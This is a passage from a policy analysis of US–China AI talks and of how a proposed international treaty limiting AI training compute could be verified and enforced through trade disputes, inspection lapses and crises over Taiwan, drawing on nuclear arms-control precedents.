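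The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any major military action involving AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. The Chinese account used only the general phrase about human control and did not mention military systems. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding.

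United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December, and it is unclear whether the round took place. If it did not, that alone would not show that the chip dispute prevented it.

### Linkage or a shared agenda

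Many other issues came up at the same meetings as AI, but that alone does not show that either government made one issue depend on another.

| Issue | What happened | Link to the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 2024 | China raised them in Geneva | Documented as a complaint, but not as a condition |
| Chips and rare earths, 2025 | The United States eased chip controls as part of a minerals deal | Documented linkage, but in trade talks |
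| Chip rule, November 2026 | China threatened countermeasures and still met | None shown |
| Tariffs and farm purchases | The same summits and officials dealt with them | Shared agenda |
| Taiwan | Xi raised it in Shenzhen, as well as AI | Shared agenda |

There is no public evidence that China or the United States has tied Taiwan to their AI dialogue. Of the issues not yet tied to it, Taiwan is the most likely to be, because China has already stopped arms control talks with the United States over Taiwan.

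Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks because they share negotiators with the trade talks. The overlap is useful because Bessent and He already meet often and can speak for their leaders. But if a tariff dispute stopped their meetings, the AI dialogue would probably stop too, even if neither government intended it.

The talks survived the November rule, which shows they were partly shielded from the export controls, but neither government had yet been asked to reveal how many chips it had or to train smaller models. A compute limit would be much harder to keep separate from the controls, because China would have to disclose its chips to the government that is trying to restrict its access to them.

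The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that China has extended its suspension of some mineral restrictions until that month, while the United States complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the truce lapses and the incident channel keeps working, that will be the best evidence so far that the channel is shielded from trade disputes.

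## Designing an AI agreement to survive other disputes

The AI incident channel might outlast the trade truce because it requires little of either government. An agreement to limit AI training would require much more, since foreign inspectors would have to keep working in data centres for years, whatever else went wrong between the two countries. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one and studied how governments could verify it. They have written much more about catching cheats than about keeping the agreement going through a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan.

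### The enforcement terms of a 2025 draft

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what they estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring.

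The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would track chips and monitor their use, but either council member could veto its decisions. A suspected violation would go through these steps:

1. The government that has the concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
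2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the first government can ask the council for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

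A government would not need the council's permission to take a Protective Action, though the council would review it.

The draft also uses chips as an incentive. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. Chips might have a remote switch that lets the council disable them if it cannot verify compliance.

### Where an outside dispute could enter

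The draft guards against linkage in one place, its limits on Protective Actions. Governments may not use these actions as a pretext for conquest, regime change or seizing resources, and must publish the conditions on which they will stop. Iraq had no such assurance in the 1990s, when American leaders tied the end of the embargo to Saddam's fall. But the limits do not cover the sanctions that would normally come first, so a government could keep AI sanctions in place after the violator had complied, and add unrelated demands.

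The vetoes give both governments a bigger opportunity to bring in other disputes. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for each training run that requires it, and the draft does not restrict their reasons for refusing. During a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan, China could hold up an American company's training run without accusing the company of anything. Either government could also veto a chip sale that the technical body had approved.

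Requiring consensus would protect both countries from having their chips disabled over an unrelated dispute. But it would let either country block a challenge inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns. A government that was sure of a violation could then act alone, but its main options would be sanctions or an attack.

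The draft also has to cover Taiwan's chip factories without treating Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. This is a useful precedent for the legal form, but weaker evidence that China would accept the same arrangement for chip factories, which matter far more to China's economy and armed forces than Taiwan's reactors did.

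### What a lapse in inspections would cost

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves about 40% of that, each chip contributes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
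| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

These times assume the chips are already connected, the code and data are ready, and nothing fails. Preparation could take much longer than the run, although a government planning to cheat could do much of it in advance. Faster chips or less precise arithmetic would shorten the times. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency, Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips.

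A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that this is about the smallest site satellites can reliably detect. Foreign governments would therefore probably know that such a site existed, but without inspectors or working monitors they might not know what it was doing.

New START went without inspections for almost six years before it expired. A small excess of warheads would barely have changed the military balance in that time, but 10,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 700 times the draft's limit. The United States took almost six months to declare a violation after Russia refused an inspection in August 2022, long enough for the chips to perform about 60 times the limit. They could also reach the limit within the five days that the draft allows for an explanation.

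The three-day breakout time is how long it would take to violate the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, not to build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep producing more capable models from the same computation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the 10,000 chips more than nine months, which leaves time to notice and respond.

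But cheating during a lapse may be harder to undo with AI than with missiles. Returning inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. Inspectors might find evidence of a training run and still be unable to show that every copy of the model had been deleted.

Under the draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the host must switch them off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they are off. Under New START, Russia lost little by keeping inspectors out except access to American bases and data. Here the host would lose the use of its own data centres, so it would have a strong reason to exempt inspectors from its sanctions and persuade its allies to let them through.

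However, the inspecting country could also abuse the rule. China could recall its inspectors during a trade dispute and then say it could no longer verify American data centres. To prevent this, the rule would have to distinguish between a host refusing inspectors and the other country failing to send them. The agreement would also have to remove the vetoes, since either government could use its veto to block an order to switch off its own chips.

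### Leaving or suspending

The draft has no end date. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice, on nearly the same grounds as under the NPT, which must relate to the treaty's subject. During that year, the party would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not readily find a requirement this strong in earlier treaties.

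Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. He worries mainly that a country outside the agreement will acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. A notice period that short would let members leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving to race, so they want time to take its chips away.

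Continuing inspections through the notice period matters more than how long the period lasts. A member that is still being inspected can gain little in either four months or twelve. If inspections stop on the day it gives notice, it could use 10,000 chips to exceed the limit 40 times over in four months.

Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties had extended it by two years or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit. A fixed term makes joining easier because governments know they can leave. But a dispute in the fifth year could prevent an extension. New START expired during such a dispute, with nothing to replace it. An AI agreement with a fixed term could reduce this risk by continuing automatically unless a party objected well in advance.

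Limiting withdrawal to reasons related to the agreement's subject would help only a little. North Korea got around such a clause in the NPT, and Russia avoided the one in New START by suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. Like New START, Scher and colleagues' draft has no suspension clause, so a party could try to suspend it too.

A better text would forbid any party to suspend monitoring for any reason and treat keeping inspectors out as a violation. The IAEA already holds Iran to such a rule, but its inspectors have not got back into the enrichment plants. The clause would mainly save time, because the other parties could respond to a refusal without first arguing about whether it was lawful. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that governments could also presume from a refusal that the host has something to hide, as they do in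 nuclear non-proliferation.

Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, described by Finke, a party that is fighting in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires stays bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in New START would have barred Russia from withdrawing during the war in Ukraine, though it would not have prevented the suspension. No country has tried to leave the prohibition treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so nobody knows whether a great power at war would respect such a rule.

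### What the verification research leaves out

Much of the technical research assumes favorable politics. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume strong political support for cooperation and set enforcement aside. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They regard cutting the power to a monitored site as a reliable last resort, but in a crisis someone in the host country would have to agree to do it.

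*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done. It assumes that states can deter detectable tampering through retaliation, and says little about conventional enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious and says that it does not take political will for granted, though its proposals are also mostly about mechanisms.

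Dividing the work this way is reasonable, because governments will not sign an agreement that nobody can verify. But New START's inspection methods had worked for nine years before the pandemic, and better technology would not have persuaded Russia to resume inspections in 2023. Since no compute limit has been in force, we can only judge how to shield one by analogy with weapons treaties.

### Getting inspectors to the site

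Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that an inspection team should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours. Sanctions can stop those flights, as they did between Russia and the West in 2022. The draft offers whistleblowers safe travel documents but does not promise inspectors visas, and it lists visa bans among the penalties for a violation.

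An AI agreement could include standing visas, as New START did, and add what New START lacked:

- written permission from transit countries for inspection flights
- an exemption from every party's sanctions for inspectors' travel, fuel and equipment
- a fund, paid in advance, so that inspectors do not depend on banks that are afraid of breaking sanctions

Washington and Moscow took only ten days in March 2022 to settle their dispute over Russia's nuclear work in Iran, which suggests that governments can agree on such exemptions even in wartime.

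These measures would have answered most of Russia's complaints in August 2022, though they probably would not have kept the inspections going. They would still be useful because they remove the excuse. If a host refuses a team that has its visas, route and money in order, the other parties know within hours that the problem is political. Under an AI agreement, knowing this early could save months in which the host might otherwise train a model.

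Inspectors who live near the site would cross borders less often. Under the INF Treaty, American monitors were stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, including during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. But resident inspectors also depend on the host's tolerance, and North Korea expelled its IAEA inspectors twice.

### Who the inspectors work for

In 2022, Russia was afraid to admit American inspectors to its bases while the United States was arming Ukraine, and this was a real obstacle to inspections. Inspectors from neutral countries might have eased that fear. Scher and colleagues' draft instead sends American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres and gives both governments all the information the technical body collects. This suits two rivals that trust only their own experts, but either government could use its inspectors as spies.

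Inspectors have to be neutral in practice as well as in name. UNSCOM worked for the United Nations, but governments lent it much of its staff. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly. The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, but Iran still fears the consequences of the agency's reports.

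By analogy, neutral inspectors would help if the host is worried about who sees its secrets, but would do little if it fears what happens after they report. As a compromise, neutral staff could make the routine visits, while American and Chinese experts check the staff's methods and equipment without entering each other's most sensitive sites.

### Monitoring that continues without visits

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check an AI agreement, and several could work while inspectors were shut out. Chips could keep records of what they do, devices on the cables could check the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could add evidence from outside the site. Scher and Thiergart discuss remote checks of chips' locations, which need no visits but fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key.

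Remote monitoring can continue when a closed border keeps inspectors out, but a host that no longer wants to cooperate can disconnect the equipment. In February 2021 Iran let IAEA cameras keep recording at some sites but withheld the recordings, saying that it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022 after the agency's board criticised the country.

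Unplugging a device would at least send a clear signal, and an agreement could treat it like a refused visit. But Baker and colleagues think that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the devices on and near chips. Whistleblower schemes and interviews would be ready sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide a violation.

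Each side would also need to trust hardware that the other had helped to build, which Chinese officials were unwilling to do with Nvidia's H20. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their results disagree. This would make a secret backdoor less useful, but a fault in either processor could also stop the chip, so both governments would need an agreed way to tell a fault from sabotage.

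### Penalties that start and stop by rule

Snapback showed that a penalty can take effect without a vote that could be vetoed, but it was too slow and too broad to copy for AI. Its 30-day clock alone gives 10,000 chips enough time for ten training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. It also restored a whole set of UN sanctions at once, and Iran responded by abandoning its new arrangement with the inspectors.

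A narrower penalty might apply only to the site that inspectors could not enter. The host would switch off that site within a day or two, and if it did not, other parties would stop sending the host chips. Both measures would end the day inspectors confirmed that the site complied. Relief should also be automatic, because paragraph 22 of UN Security Council Resolution 687 let a single veto keep the embargo on Iraq in place however much Iraq disarmed.

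Keeping the penalty small also limits the damage from mistakes. A broken sensor or a cancelled flight would shut one site for a few days. But a government that was determined to cheat might accept the loss of one site, so repeated refusals would have to bring wider consequences.

Remote shutdown would be the fastest penalty and the easiest to misuse. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, an arrangement in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips. In a confrontation over Taiwan, either government might be tempted to use that power even if the other had not violated the AI agreement. Expecting this, each would have reason to secretly stockpile chips that the other could not disable. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action taken through verification equipment. Requiring their approval would make abuse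 less likely, but could make the penalty useless if the accused country had a vote.

### The case for deliberate linkage

All of these safeguards try to keep other issues out of the agreement. Some researchers would instead bring trade into it, to give governments more to lose by cheating. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that accepted similar rules, and keep the most advanced chips from those that did not. A year earlier, Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify countries that enforced agreed AI standards. Members would refuse AI-related imports from uncertified countries and might also deny them chips.

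The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a successful precedent. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade rules were probably not the only reason, because industry also found affordable substitutes and richer countries helped pay for the change.

Baker and colleagues also argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might not need export controls that ban sales to whole countries, and its companies could earn more. For China, access to chips could be the most valuable benefit of an AI agreement. That access would also add to the deterrent, as trade does in the model of pooled incentives, because China would lose its chip supply as well as American restraint if it violated the agreement.

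The chips used as a reward would, however, make cheating faster. A country that added 90,000 H100s to its first 10,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours instead of three days. Scher and colleagues therefore allow chip sales to parties only if the chips go into monitored sites, and let the council limit total production. Their draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, because a country could build up its own industry as a member and then leave. Renting out computing power would be safer than selling chips, since the supplier could cut off access, but China would be reluctant to depend on a service that Washington could end at any time.

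Access to imported chips may also lose its value as a reward. If China can make enough chips of its own, it will have little reason to accept inspections in return. It would also have reason to doubt American promises, given Washington's reversals on chip sales in 2025 and Iran's disappointment with sanctions relief.

Some of these problems would be smaller if the reward were closely related to the agreement's subject. The parties could list the chips that each member may buy, require monitoring of all of them, and let a supplier stop deliveries only after a finding that the buyer had broken the AI agreement. That would be substantive linkage, and it would keep disputes over soybeans or shipping out of the bargain. It would also require the United States to give up using those chips as leverage in other disputes. An American president might accept this in a tariff dispute, but it is hard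 to imagine one continuing to sell advanced chips to China during a blockade of Taiwan. The reward would probably disappear in the crisis that most endangered the agreement, and the limits would have to hold without it.
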